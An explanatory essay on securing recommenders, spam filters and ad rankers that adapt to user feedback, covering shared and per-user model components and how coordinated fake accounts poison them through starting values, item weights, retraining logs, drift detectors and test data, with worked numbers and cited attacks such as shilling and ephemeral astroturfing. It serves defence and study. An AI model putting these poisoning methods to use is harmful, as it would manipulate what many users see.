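# Securing machine learning systems that adapt to each user from live feedback

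## How systems learn from each user, and who might exploit it

Recommender systems, mail filters, advertising rankers and AI assistants often adapt to each user. Many combine a large shared model, which engineers periodically refit on data from all users, with a small set of numbers or notes for each user, which changes soon after that user acts. Users' behaviour thus becomes training data, and anyone who can open an account can supply some. Securing such a system means letting people's behaviour change what they see without letting a handful of accounts steer what everyone else sees.

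### What a skipped song changes

A listener skips a fast dance track after twenty seconds, and the music service plays a slower song next. The skip is *feedback*, which means anything a user does that the system learns from. Feedback can be explicit, such as ratings, thumbs up or down and the "not spam" button, or implicit, such as clicks, opened messages and replies. *Sona Technical Report* (2026), Yandex Music's detailed account of its recommender, points out that music services get mostly implicit feedback because people leave the stream playing while they do something else.

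When a listener skips a track on Yandex Music, the skip first goes into a record of that listener's last 72 hours, which holds up to 1,000 events. At the next request for music, the model uses this record and the listener's older history, including what fraction of each track played, to choose what to play. The model itself has not changed yet. The record is a *per-user component*, meaning parameters or stored notes that belong to one user and change soon after that user's feedback. The model is the *shared component*, the parameters that serve every user and come from everyone's data. Adding the skip to the record is an *online update*, a change the system makes as feedback arrives, without reprocessing all past data.

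Spotify's per-user component is more compact, at 120 numbers per listener. *Generalized User Representations for Transfer Learning* (Fazelnia, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes the encoder, a neural network that compresses a listener's history over the past week, month and six months into these numbers. Spotify recomputes them daily for more than 600 million users. It also updates them several times during the day for active listeners, because batch processing alone takes two to three days to respond to a change of taste. The same encoder computes a new listener's *starting value* from facts such as country and from any artists and languages the person picked at sign-up. The encoder is the shared component, and Spotify refits it only once every few months. Periodic refitting on a stored log of feedback is called *batch retraining*.

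A single skip can therefore affect both components. It changes the listener's own component within minutes or hours. It also enters the log that the company uses to retrain the shared component, which very slightly changes what other listeners hear.

The second effect can take anywhere from under an hour to several months. Yandex Music also updates its shared component online. New parameters reach the live service every ten minutes, and the median time from a listener's action to a live model trained on it is 45 minutes. This delay is the time a company has to check feedback before it affects everyone. A company that retrains every few months can have people examine most of the log first, but in 45 minutes only automatic checks are practical, and Yandex runs fraud and bot filters at that stage. A shared component that changes only at batch retraining is therefore easier to defend.

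### Why services adapt, and why they still share a model

People want different things, and making a general model more accurate does not change that. In *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, Chang, Yih and McCann studied messages that one recipient could reasonably want and another could reasonably call spam. They concluded that even an optimal filter will do badly on such mail unless it takes the user's preferences into account. Suppose a shop sends its newsletter to 100 people, and 60 want it while 40 consider it spam. A filter that treats every copy alike will be wrong for at least 40 of them, however well it is trained.

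People differ in which emails they consider important. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, by Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, describes a Gmail feature that ranks mail by how likely the recipient is to act on it. Google gave each user a separate statistical model and updated it as often as it could. Even one person's feedback can be inconsistent. *Transformers in music recommendation* (Subbiah and Aggarwal, 2024) gives the example of a YouTube Music listener who usually skips fast songs but wants them at the gym, so a skip at home is poor evidence of what that listener wants during a workout.

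Giving each person a wholly separate model fails for lack of data, although it would be very secure because one user's feedback could not affect another's model. In *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*, Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) found that labelling in an open mail system roughly follows a power law: a few people label a great deal, most label very little, and many never label anything. Their own data held 3.2 million messages from 400,000 users over fourteen days, an average of eight per user, and the typical user had fewer because the distribution was so skewed. They left purely individual filters out of their results because the performance was "abysmal" for many users.

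With enough memory for the parameters, adding a personal filter to a shared one cut the spam reaching inboxes by 30% compared with the shared filter alone. People who had supplied few or no labels also benefited.

The same division now appears in language models. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) describes a model that stores each user's preferences in about 32,000 numbers, which can change online while all the shared parameters stay fixed. In its experiments, updating only those numbers was enough for users with dense histories, but users with sparse histories could also benefit from updates to some of the shared parts. Some sharing seems hard to avoid wherever most people give little feedback, and sharing gives an attacker a way to reach other users.

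### False feedback

Anyone can open an account with a large mail provider. Attenberg and colleagues warned that spammers do so to give false feedback that trains the filter to let their messages through. This is *data poisoning*, which means changing what a model learns by supplying misleading training data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. In a system that learns from its users, an attacker can insert a sample with a click, without breaking in.

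One click has very little effect, so attackers use many accounts. *Coordinated accounts* are accounts that give feedback towards a common aim, whether they are fake, hijacked or run by willing people. Research on recommenders has long called the fake-account version shilling. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) describes an attacker who registers many accounts and submits forged ratings or interactions to promote an item or demote a competitor's.

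An attacker does not need to know much about the system. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), the attacker has no access to the model's parameters or training procedure. The fake accounts receive recommendation lists as any account would, and the attack uses those lists to adjust itself over several rounds. The paper measures success by whether the promoted item appears near the top of honest users' lists. This measure is sensible because an item that rises only in the fake accounts' lists harms nobody.

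An attacker can also corrupt a single user's profile, for instance with a web page that makes a visitor's browser send searches the visitor never intended. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) distinguishes this "profile pollution," which acts on an already trained model, from poisoning, which uses fake users to influence training. In a system with per-user and shared components, pollution acts through the victim's per-user component and poisoning through the shared one. The distinction is somewhat less clear in practice, since a polluted history also enters the log for the next batch retraining.

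### Three questions about an attack

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, sorted attacks on learning systems by three questions that security researchers still use.

Does the attack change the training, or only probe the finished model? They call the first kind causative and the second exploratory. Does it let bad things through or block good ones? Letting bad things through violates the system's integrity, and blocking good ones violates its availability. Is it aimed at one target or at everything? Here the terms are targeted and indiscriminate. The answers are independent of one another, which gives eight classes, although Barreno and colleagues stress that each question has a range of answers, the last one especially. Their spam examples fill in the first two questions:

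| | Lets bad mail through (integrity) | Blocks good mail (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes training (causative) | Harmless messages reuse the words of a planned spam, so the filter learns to treat those words as innocent | Spam padded with everyday words teaches the filter that everyday words are a sign of spam |
| Only probes the model (exploratory) | The spammer disguises the wording of a message until it passes | The attacker floods an inbox with unwanted mail |

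Any of the four can be targeted or indiscriminate. A spammer might prepare the filter to accept one particular message, or to accept any one of several variants, and then use whichever gets through.

False feedback belongs in the upper row. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had earlier tested the type of attack in the upper right-hand cell on SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, assuming that an organisation retrains it about once a week. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless, though the attack messages were enormously long. The experiment also restricted the attacker by labelling every attack message as spam in training. Nelson and colleagues noted that attack messages labelled as good mail could enable more powerful attacks that put spam in the inbox. A "not spam" button lets every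 account holder apply that label.

NIST's current classification keeps integrity and availability and adds privacy, which covers attacks that extract information about the training data or the model. It also classifies attacks by what the attacker controls and how much the attacker knows. The integrity and availability categories need some adjustment for recommenders, because songs don't divide cleanly into good and bad. Recommendation lists also have a fixed length, so an attacker who uses false feedback to promote one item into a list of ten also pushes another out.

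### Who would do this

Several of the likely attackers want money. A seller wants a product, song or app to appear in more people's lists, and fake accounts are worth buying as long as they cost less than the extra sales bring in. A spammer makes the same calculation about messages. Others want to block a rival's business. Barreno and colleagues imagine a merchant who gets a security system to block a competitor's customers as intruders, and Nelson and colleagues imagine a company that stops competing bids from reaching the client. This kind of attack is probably the hardest for users to report, because people see the spam in their inbox but few notice that a bid they weren't expecting is missing.

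Other campaigns aren't meant to sell a product. *How AI is already being poisoned against you*, a blog post by the security company F-Secure, lists spreading disinformation, changing public opinion and discrediting individuals or brands among the uses of manipulated recommendations. Pranksters may only want to put an absurd result at the top of a page. Political and prank campaigns can often work without fake accounts because enough people will willingly take part using accounts they have held for years. Checks for fake accounts won't detect this kind of manipulation.

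According to F-Secure, an attacker who knows how a particular user has behaved on a service could in theory target that user alone by getting a malicious app or an impostor's account recommended to them. Such an attack may need very little feedback, so a defender who watches for sudden surges can miss it.

Two kinds of honest user can look like these attackers in a log. The first kind has unusual tastes. Attenberg and colleagues describe a hypothetical user, Barney, who likes mail containing the word "viagra", which most people consider a sign of spam. Barney's labels contradict nearly everyone else's but accurately reflect what Barney wants. The system should give them a lot of weight in Barney's own component and very little in the shared one.

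Organised users with a grievance are a harder case. Several thousand listeners might agree to give a thumbs-down to everything from a record company that has withdrawn a favourite artist's albums. Some of them really have stopped wanting the company's music, so their feedback is accurate. Others mark down songs they still enjoy in order to do damage, so their feedback is misleading. The service receives the same thumbs-down from both groups. Discarding all coordinated feedback would lose real complaints along with false ones, so it is better to treat coordination as a reason to look closer than as proof of an attack.

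### The problem to solve

Barreno and colleagues describe the ability to adapt as a vulnerability in its own right, but these services cannot work without it. A music service that ignored skips could not be misled by false ones, but it would be of little use to its listeners. The designer can decide how much feedback changes the model, for which users, and how easily the operator can reverse the change.

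It is fairly clear that skipping the dance track should change the listener's own next song at once and barely affect a stranger's. Reversing the skip's effect is less straightforward. In the talk *Personalization in the Era of LLMs*, Spotify engineer Verma describes Taste Profile, a feature that shows listeners what the service has inferred about them and lets them choose which parts should stop shaping their recommendations. This gives listeners control over the inferences, but it does not necessarily delete the underlying listening records, and a shared component already trained on those records would still be affected by them.

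## Dividing the model into a shared part and a per-user part

How widely the effect of one skip spreads depends on which parameters the skip can change and by how much. Engineers worked out most of the options between 2010 and 2021, in systems whose central prediction can be written in one line of algebra. The recommenders of 2026 are far larger, and many no longer keep separate weights for each user, but their designers still face the same choices, which are easier to see in the older systems.

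### A user's weights and everyone's features

At Berkeley, Crankshaw, Bailis and colleagues built Velox, a prototype for running personalised models, and described it in 2015 in *The Missing Piece in Complex Analytics*. Their running example is a music service. Velox describes each song by d numbers, called features, one of which might measure how much of a party anthem the song is. Each listener has d weights, one per feature. To predict a rating, the system multiplies each weight by its feature and adds up the results:

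prediction(u, x) = w_u · f(x, θ)

Here w_u are the weights of listener u, which form the per-user part of the model. The function f turns song x into features using parameters θ, which are the shared part. f can be a lookup table or a deep neural network without changing the rest of the design.

When a listener rates a song, Velox refits that listener's weights and leaves θ alone. It uses ridge regression, which looks for weights that predict the listener's ratings well but are also small:

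w_u = (FᵀF + λI)⁻¹ FᵀY

F has one row of features for each song the listener has rated, Y holds the ratings, I is the identity matrix, and the constant λ sets the penalty on large weights. Solving this from scratch takes work proportional to d³. A new rating adds only one row to F, so the Sherman–Morrison formula can update the stored inverse with work proportional to d². For 100 features, that is roughly ten thousand steps instead of a million. The prototype solved from scratch each time, and Crankshaw and colleagues still found the delay acceptable. Since no listener's ratings appear in another listener's formula, many machines can run these updates at once without conflict.

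The constant λ produces *shrinkage*, which keeps a per-user component near a common starting value until there is enough evidence to move it. In the formula above, that value is zero, but Velox starts each new listener with the average of all existing listeners' weights. The formula doesn't include this average, so applying the formula to a listener's first rating would discard it. A designer can fix this by fitting the ridge regression to the difference between the listener's ratings and what the average weights predict, then adding the resulting weights to the average.

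Suppose the repaired version has a single feature that equals 1 for fast songs. The average weight on it is 0.2, a skip counts as a rating of −1, and λ is 4. After n skips of fast songs, the listener's weight has moved n/(n + 4) of the way from 0.2 to −1. One skip covers a fifth of the distance and takes the weight to −0.04. Four skips cover half of it, and sixteen cover four fifths. If λ were 1, the first skip would cover half the distance.

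The shared features change much less often, because they describe patterns across all listeners, which move slowly. Velox decides when to retrain them by watching its own errors: for each user, in a cross-validation test at each update, and on a pool of songs that it picks partly to learn about and not just to please the listener. When any of these errors passes a preset threshold, the system retrains θ on the stored ratings, recomputes the users' weights and labels the result as a new version, so that an operator can return to an earlier one. (A threshold has an odd side effect: false feedback raises the measured error, so it could bring a retraining forward.)

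Crankshaw and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost by leaving θ fixed between retrainings, using MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They began with ten ratings from each user and then added seven more. Updating only the users' weights improved accuracy by 1.6%, compared with 2.3% for retraining everything, so it achieved about 70% of the gain. I expect that share to be lower for news or advertising, where items are new each day and a user's weights are of little help until an item has useful features.

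### A personal correction to a global score

Gmail's Priority Inbox, which is five years older than Velox, adds where Velox multiplies. For each message, Aberdeen and colleagues computed one score from global weights g and another from the recipient's own weights w, and summed them:

s = Σ fᵢgᵢ + Σ fᵢwᵢ,  p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The fᵢ are features of the message, such as the percentage of the sender's mail that this recipient reads. The personal sum also includes some features that the global model lacks. The total s is the log odds that the recipient will act on the message, so a score of zero means a probability p of 50%.

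Google updated the global weights separately and held them fixed while updating each recipient's personal weights. The personal weights therefore record only how a recipient differs from everybody else. A recipient whose personal weights are all zero gets the global ranking, which avoids the mismatch in Velox. Engineers can also improve the global model, for instance by adding a feature, and every user benefits at once. Attenberg and colleagues used a similar sum of shared and personal scores for spam.

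After the recipient has had a chance to see a message, the system changes each personal weight as follows:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + fᵢ · sgn(e) · max(|e| − ε, 0) / (‖f‖² + 1/(2C))

The error e is 1 − p if the recipient acted on the message within a set period, and −p if not. Errors smaller in magnitude than the tolerance ε don't change the weights. The term ‖f‖² is the sum of the squared features, and the constant C sets how far one message can move the weights.

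Suppose a message has ten features equal to 1 and the rest zero. The model gave it a 20% chance of being opened, and the recipient opened it. The error is 0.8, and the formula subtracts ε, here 0.1, to get 0.7. The model would then give an identical message a 22% chance if C is 0.01, 29% if C is 0.1 and 33% if C is 1. Raising C further makes hardly any difference, because the score of a repeated message can't rise by more than 0.7.

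Google set C for each message according to its confidence in the label. A manual correction got a higher C than an action from which the recipient's opinion had to be inferred. Personal models got a higher C than the global model, and new users' models got the highest so that they would learn quickly. Each message updated both models once. A new account's feedback therefore had a large effect on its own inbox and a small effect on the weights everyone shared.

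C and λ both slow the model's adaptation, but in different ways. C limits the size of each update. Nothing in the formula later pulls the weights back, so a long run of consistent feedback can move them far as long as the predictions keep missing by more than ε. In ridge regression, λ keeps pulling the weights back, and the user's accumulated feedback has to outweigh that pull.

Aberdeen and colleagues tested the design on 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand. The global model was wrong on 45% of them. Adding personal weights cut this to 38%, and adding a personal threshold, the score above which a message counts as important, cut it to 31%. People mostly mark messages that Gmail has got wrong, so these error rates are much higher than for ordinary mail, where accuracy was about 80% as judged by what recipients did, but the comparison is still informative. The threshold is a single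 number per user, yet adding it removed as many errors as adding the hundreds of personal weights. It was also the fastest part of the system to adapt, since Gmail moved it in real time when a user marked several messages in the same direction.

### Carrying earlier evidence forward

LinkedIn uses the same kind of sum with more terms. Ouyang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental Learning for Personalized Recommender Systems*, explain it with job recommendations:

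score = x · β_fixed + z · β_member + z′ · β_job

The first term uses weights common to everyone, called fixed effects. The others use small sets of weights that belong to one member or one job, called random effects. The features for these terms are x, z and z′. The general method is called GLMix, short for generalised linear mixed effects models. LinkedIn trains the fixed effects first, then trains the random effects on what the fixed effects don't explain, and alternates between the two until the weights settle. This probably keeps some unusual tastes out of the shared weights, because a member's own weights can account for them.

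In 2021 LinkedIn updated the fixed effects about once a month and the random effects about once a day. Training the random effects alone often took six to twelve hours, and in that time LinkedIn might have shown a new advertisement to thousands of people.

To shorten that delay for advertising, Ramanath, Salomatin and colleagues (2021), in *Lambda Learner*, left the fixed effects on a schedule of one retraining every few days and updated the small models within minutes. These small models belong to an ad, a campaign or an advertiser. The system collects recent clicks and non-clicks for one ad, scores each with the fixed effects, and then looks for the ad's new weights β by minimising

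loss on the new batch + (δ/2)(β − β_prev)ᵀH(β − β_prev) + (λ/2)‖β‖²

The middle term penalizes moving away from the previous weights β_prev. The matrix H records how much evidence supports each weight, so that well-supported weights are harder to move. The posterior from the last update (the estimate of the weights and their uncertainty after seeing that data) becomes the prior for the next one, so the system never has to reprocess old clicks. The forgetting factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts old evidence a little at every update.

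An example with a single weight shows what δ does. Two ads both have a weight of 0.5, but the established ad has 400 units of evidence behind it and the new ad has 20. Each receives a batch worth 20 units that points to −0.5. With δ at 0.95, and ignoring the small λ term, the established ad's weight falls to 0.45 and the new ad's to about −0.01. The established ad's evidence becomes 0.95 × 400 + 20 = 400, so it stays constant as long as batches of that size keep arriving. Without forgetting, the evidence would grow for as long as the ad ran, and eventually no batch could move the weight noticeably, even if people had tired of the ad.

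Ramanath and colleagues found that smaller batches worked best with a δ closer to 1. This makes sense because smaller batches mean more frequent updates, and each update discounts old evidence by δ. At a δ of 0.95, old evidence loses half its weight after 13 or 14 updates, which takes about seven hours if the system updates every half hour and more than two days if it updates every four hours. Changing the update interval without changing δ therefore also changes how long old evidence affects the model.

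Lambda Learner tested its method by replaying a few weeks of advertising logs. A model that received no updates got steadily worse over three days, while the Lambda Learner model showed no significant decline. It also outperformed full retraining with an eight-hour delay. On the live service, engagement with new advertisers' ads rose by 1.76%, and the platform's revenue rose by 2.59%. Existing advertisers saw modest gains, as expected, since the method mainly helps the system learn about things it hasn't seen before.

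Incremental updates don't remove the need for batch retraining. Each one replaces the full history with an approximation, and the approximations can add up. Ouyang and colleagues periodically retrain from scratch on weeks or months of data for this reason. Retraining in turn produces weights that are already hours old, so Lambda Learner replays the last few hours of feedback on top of them. (An operator who cleans the log before retraining would need to clean the replayed hours too.)

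### What the fast part holds today

Some recent designs are still close to Velox. In *Real-time and personalized product recommendations for large e-commerce platforms*, Tolloso, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) worked with the clothing company H&M and gave each shopper a small neural network. It begins as a copy of a shared network that places similar products near one another. As the shopper clicks and buys, the system adjusts the copy to move the chosen products closer together, which also moves products like them. Each copy takes up 700 kilobytes, far more than Spotify's 120 numbers per listener. Copies for all 1.3 million customers in H&M's public dataset would take up roughly 0.9 terabytes, which a large company can store.

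A running average takes much less computation. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, uses one in its advertising system, which serves more than 400 million people a day. *CS3* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how each user has a vector and, whenever the user responds to an ad, that vector moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the ad's vector. The fraction serves the same purpose as the forgetting factor at LinkedIn. Each ad also has a matching vector that moves towards the users who respond to it.

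LinkedIn has replaced the older ranker for its main feed with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* that the model takes as input a list of up to 1,000 posts the member was recently shown, together with what the member did about each. The model has no weights reserved for remembering the member, so the list serves as its memory, much as at Yandex Music. For members with fewer than ten recorded actions, the engineers add a summary of the member's profile, which serves as a starting value and improved one measure of ranking accuracy by more than 2%.

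In the older systems, an engineer could tell from λ or C how far one piece of feedback would move a user's weights. When the per-user component is a list of events instead of weights, the shared model determines how much each event matters, and the effect may differ between users. The only practical way to measure it is to add or remove events and see how the ranking changes. Language models with a small block of learned numbers for each user, as in *Beyond Retrieval*, are closer to the older systems in this respect, because engineers can still limit how far those numbers move.

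### How often each part changes

Daily retraining is common in 2026. *TubiFM* (2026) reports that Tubi, a video streaming service, retrains its ranking model every day on recent viewing, and *TransX Technical Report* (2026) describes a daily update for a recommender in production. The model in *Gryphon-v2* (2026), which handled recommendations for a share of live traffic in an experiment, was updated every ten minutes. *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) describes a system that trains the whole model once a day and in between updates only its tables of numbers for individual IDs, such as users and products. The table below compares these with the systems already described.

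| System | Shared part changes | Fast part, and when it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tolloso and colleagues (offline tests) | One to four times a month | Each shopper's network, every one to nine interactions |
| Ramanath and colleagues | Every few days | Models for ads, campaigns and advertisers, within minutes |
| Hertel and colleagues | Daily | Each member's stored history, daily |
| *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* | Daily | Tables for individual IDs, during the day |
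| Wang and colleagues | Within an hour, often about 30 minutes | Averages for each user and ad, in the same cycle |
| *Gryphon-v2* | Every ten minutes | Each user's history, read at each request |

Updates need to arrive quickly because delays make the model less accurate. *QuickUpdate* (Matam, Ramezani and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in one of Meta's largest recommendation models. After a seven-hour delay, the accuracy loss was more than 0.6%, while the most Meta would accept from such engineering compromises was 0.01%.

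The size of their models limits how quickly these companies can update them. More than 99% of Meta's model consists of tables with one row of numbers for each user, video or other item, and 58% of the model changed in ten minutes of training. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 10% of such tables at ByteDance changed in the same time. It calculates that copying a tenth of a 200-terabyte model to the machines that serve users would take over 26 minutes on an ordinary data-centre network. Meta sent only the rows that had changed in the most important ways, with an occasional complete copy. Sending 5% of the rows kept the loss within the limit for more than six hours.

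This evidence doesn't show that every part of a model has to be fresh. Meta's measurement compares a wholly fresh model with a wholly stale one, and the MovieLens result suggests that updating the right small part can recover most of the difference. The two-speed design takes advantage of this by freezing the large shared layers during the day. Its engineers do so to keep the model's internal description of users stable, but those are also the layers where a bad update would affect every user.

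### How strongly to hold the fast part back

Shrinkage has to be strong enough to keep a user's component from fitting noise, but weak enough to let it learn what the user has clearly shown. Tolloso and colleagues got some evidence on this by varying how long they let the personal networks adapt. In one version they deleted every shopper's network at the end of each day, returning everyone to the starting value. On their private shopping data, this version scored 0.0336 on F1, a measure that combines the share of suggestions that were right with the share of purchases they covered. A week of uninterrupted adaptation raised the score to 0.0407, but it was 0.0369 after two weeks and 0.0354 after three. The public H&M data showed a similar rise and fall, with the peak at two weeks. The spread between test runs was about as large as the differences between weeks, so the exact peak means little.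 Still, it appears that adapting for longer isn't always better when nothing pulls the networks back toward the starting value.

The amount of shrinkage can also depend on the kind of feedback. Tolloso and colleagues count a purchase four times as heavily as a click and suggest training the network for more steps after purchases. This is the same idea as Gmail's higher C for manual corrections. Actions that take more effort or money are usually better evidence of what somebody wants, and they are also harder or more expensive to fake.

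Designers must choose what the model is pulled towards as well as how hard. If each day's model is held only to the previous day's, many small steps in one direction can still take it far from where it started. This is called *drift*, whether it comes from a real change in what people want or from manipulation. *LiRank* (Borisyuk, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which describes the large neural networks that followed GLMix at LinkedIn, penalises distance from two earlier models, yesterday's and the one from the last full retraining. A number between 0 and 1, the "cold weight", divides the penalty between them. At 0 only yesterday's model counts, and higher values tie the new model more tightly to the last full retraining. LinkedIn's engineers wanted to stop the network forgetting what it had learned from older data. The tie to the last full retraining would also resist a slow push by an attacker,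 provided that the retraining was itself clean.

### Whether the fast part belongs to a user or an item

In Velox and Priority Inbox, the fast part belongs to a user. In Lambda Learner it belongs to an ad, and Kuaishou has one for users and one for ads. The choice depends mostly on what the system has the least data about. A mail provider can learn what newsletters look like from years of messages, but each recipient has a different opinion of them. An advertising system may have plenty of data on a member but none on an ad that went live five minutes ago.

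Items, like users, can use data from larger groups. Lambda Learner also has weights for the campaign and the advertiser, so it can use what it learned from an advertiser's earlier ads to score a new one. The system also deliberately shows some ads it is unsure about, using a method called Thompson sampling. For each ad, it draws a set of weights at random from the range that the evidence still allows. An ad with little evidence therefore sometimes gets a high score by chance, and the system can learn from how users respond to it.

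Models that read long user histories still need this item-level information. Hertel and colleagues dropped about 80% of the old ranker's features when they moved to the transformer, but they had to keep the counts of how popular each post was, which improved one measure of ranking accuracy by 2.5%. A member's own history can't show that a post published an hour ago is doing well with other people.

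The two kinds of fast part pose very different security risks. A user's weights affect what that user sees, while an ad's weights affect everyone to whom the system might show the ad. An item's fast part is therefore part of the shared component, even if it contains few numbers, and it changes within minutes. Feedback moves it most easily when the item is new. In the illustration above, the same batch of feedback lowered the established ad from 0.5 to 0.45 and the new one almost to zero, so the first people to react to a new item have an unusually large influence on who else sees it.

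## Tracing how feedback from some accounts reaches other people

If someone opens an account on a music service built like Velox and gives the top rating to every song from one record company, the account's weights change and its playlists fill with that company's songs. No other listener's weights change, because the formula for a listener's weights uses only that listener's own ratings. Even a thousand such accounts would distort only their own playlists.

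This protection covers only the per-user weights, and only until the next retraining. An attacker can get around it in six ways. Four use something that users share: the starting value for new users, the fast-changing item weights, the log used for batch retraining, and the measurements engineers use to judge the model. The other two affect the victim's own weights, either by sending the victim something to react to or by taking over the victim's account.

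### Starting values for new users

Velox sets a new listener's first weights to the average of all existing users' weights, including those of false accounts.

As an illustration, take a service with 1,000,000 users, whose honest weights for one category of music average 0.10. An attacker controls 1% of the accounts and pushes the weight in each of them to 5.0. The starting value becomes

0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 5.0 = 0.099 + 0.050 = 0.149

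which is a rise of 49%. The 10,000 false accounts now supply a third of the value that every new listener receives.

Whether anyone notices the change depends on how the system uses the weight. If the weight were the only term in a log-odds score like Gmail's, the predicted probability would rise from 52.5% to 53.7%. That is a small change for one listener and one song. But many songs have nearly equal scores, and the change applies to every new listener, so it could determine which of two similar songs thousands of people hear first.

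An attacker with fewer accounts can compensate by using more extreme weights. If 0.1% of accounts could reach a weight of 50, the starting value would again be about 0.15. If no weight could exceed 1, then 1% of accounts would raise it only to 0.109. Ridge regression with a single feature equal to 1 and ratings between −1 and 1 keeps weights within that limit, but many models have no limit, so engineers may clip extreme weights or use the median instead of the average.

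The starting value matters less as a listener gives more feedback. With λ at 4, it still counts for half of the listener's weight after four ratings and for a third after eight. Many listeners never give that many ratings.

Feedback reaches other people by this path as soon as the service recomputes the average. To detect this, engineers can keep a history of starting values and compare the mean of users' weights with the median. In the illustration, the mean rises by half while the median hardly moves. Engineers can also open test accounts periodically and check what the service offers them first.

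### Weights that belong to an item or an advertiser

In LinkedIn's Lambda Learner, everyone's clicks change the weights of ads, campaigns and advertisers within minutes. According to Ramanath and colleagues, the system can start an update when people have seen an ad a certain number of times, when enough time has passed, or when its estimate is still very uncertain, as it is for a new ad. A burst of false activity can therefore make the system train on that activity sooner. False clicks on one ad can also help or harm the same advertiser's other ads, because the ads share weights.

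Lists of popular topics pool feedback in the same way, with simpler arithmetic. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) investigated false trends in Turkey on Twitter, now called X, which at the time refreshed its list of trending topics every five minutes. One operator would make many accounts post the same keyword almost simultaneously, then delete the posts a few minutes later. Most of these keywords reached the list about five minutes after the posts, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other trends.

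Twitter's algorithm didn't check whether the posts still existed. In 71% of the cases that Elmas and colleagues could time, the attackers had deleted every post before the keyword appeared on the trends list. Users who clicked on the trend couldn't see how it had got there and had nothing to report as spam.

Real people then took up some of these topics. The slogan "Syrians Get Out" reached the list through such an attack and started a public controversy, and many people posted about it sincerely. Deleting the original false posts from the data would have had little effect by then, because sincere posts were keeping the topic popular.

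The timing of the posts and deletions also exposed the attackers. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023), a later study of the same attacks, found that the posts usually appeared within a minute of one another and that operators reused the same accounts. A service that erases deleted posts or withdrawn ratings from its security log would lose its best evidence of such attacks.

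Fast-changing numbers can also describe a pair of items. Many recommenders count how often people who view one item also view another, which is called co-visitation. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) worked out which items an attacker with a limited number of false visits should link, and tested the attack on services including YouTube, eBay and Amazon. New items can be linked with very few visits. In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues linked two of their own new YouTube videos by asking volunteers to watch one after the other, which took only 65 views of the first and 68 of the second. Linking two popular videos would presumably take many more, just as new clicks have less effect on an ad that already has a lot of data.

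One useful check is to split an item's feedback by the age of the accounts that gave it. A difference between new and old accounts is only a reason to investigate, because young people or newcomers may really like something that established users don't.

### The log for batch retraining

Velox and Lambda Learner both store the feedback they receive for later retraining, so feedback from a fake account that affects no other users at first can affect all of them once the shared component is retrained on it.

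Suppose one feature measures how much of a party anthem a song is, and a slow song scores 0.1 on it. Hundreds of fake accounts give top ratings to well-known party songs and to the slow song. At the next retraining, the model fits these ratings by raising the slow song's score to 0.3. For a real listener with a weight of 2 on that feature, its contribution to the song's predicted rating rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The listener's weight hasn't changed, and nothing in their history explains why the service has started recommending the song.

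Retraining can also change the weights of honest listeners who have given no new ratings. Crankshaw and colleagues point out that song features and user weights depend on each other. When the song features change, the system refits each listener's weights to them, so the same ratings may produce different weights.

The false accounts can promote an item indirectly. The attack in *IndirectAD* (2025) uses a second item, called a trigger, to connect the promoted item to the targeted users. In tests on four public datasets and three recommender models, the attack increased the promoted item's exposure with fake profiles amounting to as little as 0.05% of users. In the service with a million users, that would be 500 accounts. Live services have account checks that public datasets lack, so the same number might have less effect there. A reviewer who looks only at the promoted item's feedback may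 miss the part of the attack that uses the trigger.

LinkedIn's per-member weights offer some protection here, since they can keep some unusual tastes out of the shared weights. This probably works well against one odd account but less well against 500 that behave alike, because the shared weights are designed to learn patterns common to many accounts.

Feedback that takes this path reaches other people at the next retraining. To look for its effects, engineers can run the old and new models on the same users' histories, list the items that moved most between the two, and find out whose feedback moved them.

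### Error monitors and test data

False feedback can make Velox retrain earlier, and it can have a larger effect in systems that use drift detectors, which are programs that watch a model's errors or incoming data for signs of change. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes how these systems usually respond. At a first warning, the system starts saving recent examples and training a new model on them. If the signs of change get stronger, it replaces the old model with the new one.

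This gives recent feedback a lot of influence. Suppose 2,000 of the 1,000,000 examples in a system's log, or 0.2%, are false ones supplied by an attacker. If all of them fall among the 10,000 examples saved after a warning, they make up 20% of the replacement's training data.

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish false examples scattered through the data from those that form a consistent pattern. Scattered ones are unlikely to trigger an alarm, but they can slow the model's response to a real change. A consistent pattern can trigger a false alarm, or contradict a real change so strongly that the model doesn't adapt at all. It is also harder to filter out, because examples that resemble one another don't look like errors. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing detectors can't separate planted changes from real ones because they measure how much the data has changed without examining what the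 new data contains.

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) show in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that commonly used drift detectors miss some patterns of change. A lack of alerts therefore doesn't prove that the data is clean.

False feedback can also enter the data for testing new models, where it can make a model that is worse for honest users score higher than the current one. For example, a test set might contain 10,000 events, of which 100 are false. The current model predicts 80% of the honest events correctly and none of the false ones, so it gets 7,920 right. A new model that has learned the false pattern predicts only 79.5% of the honest events correctly but all 100 false ones, so it gets about 7,970 right.

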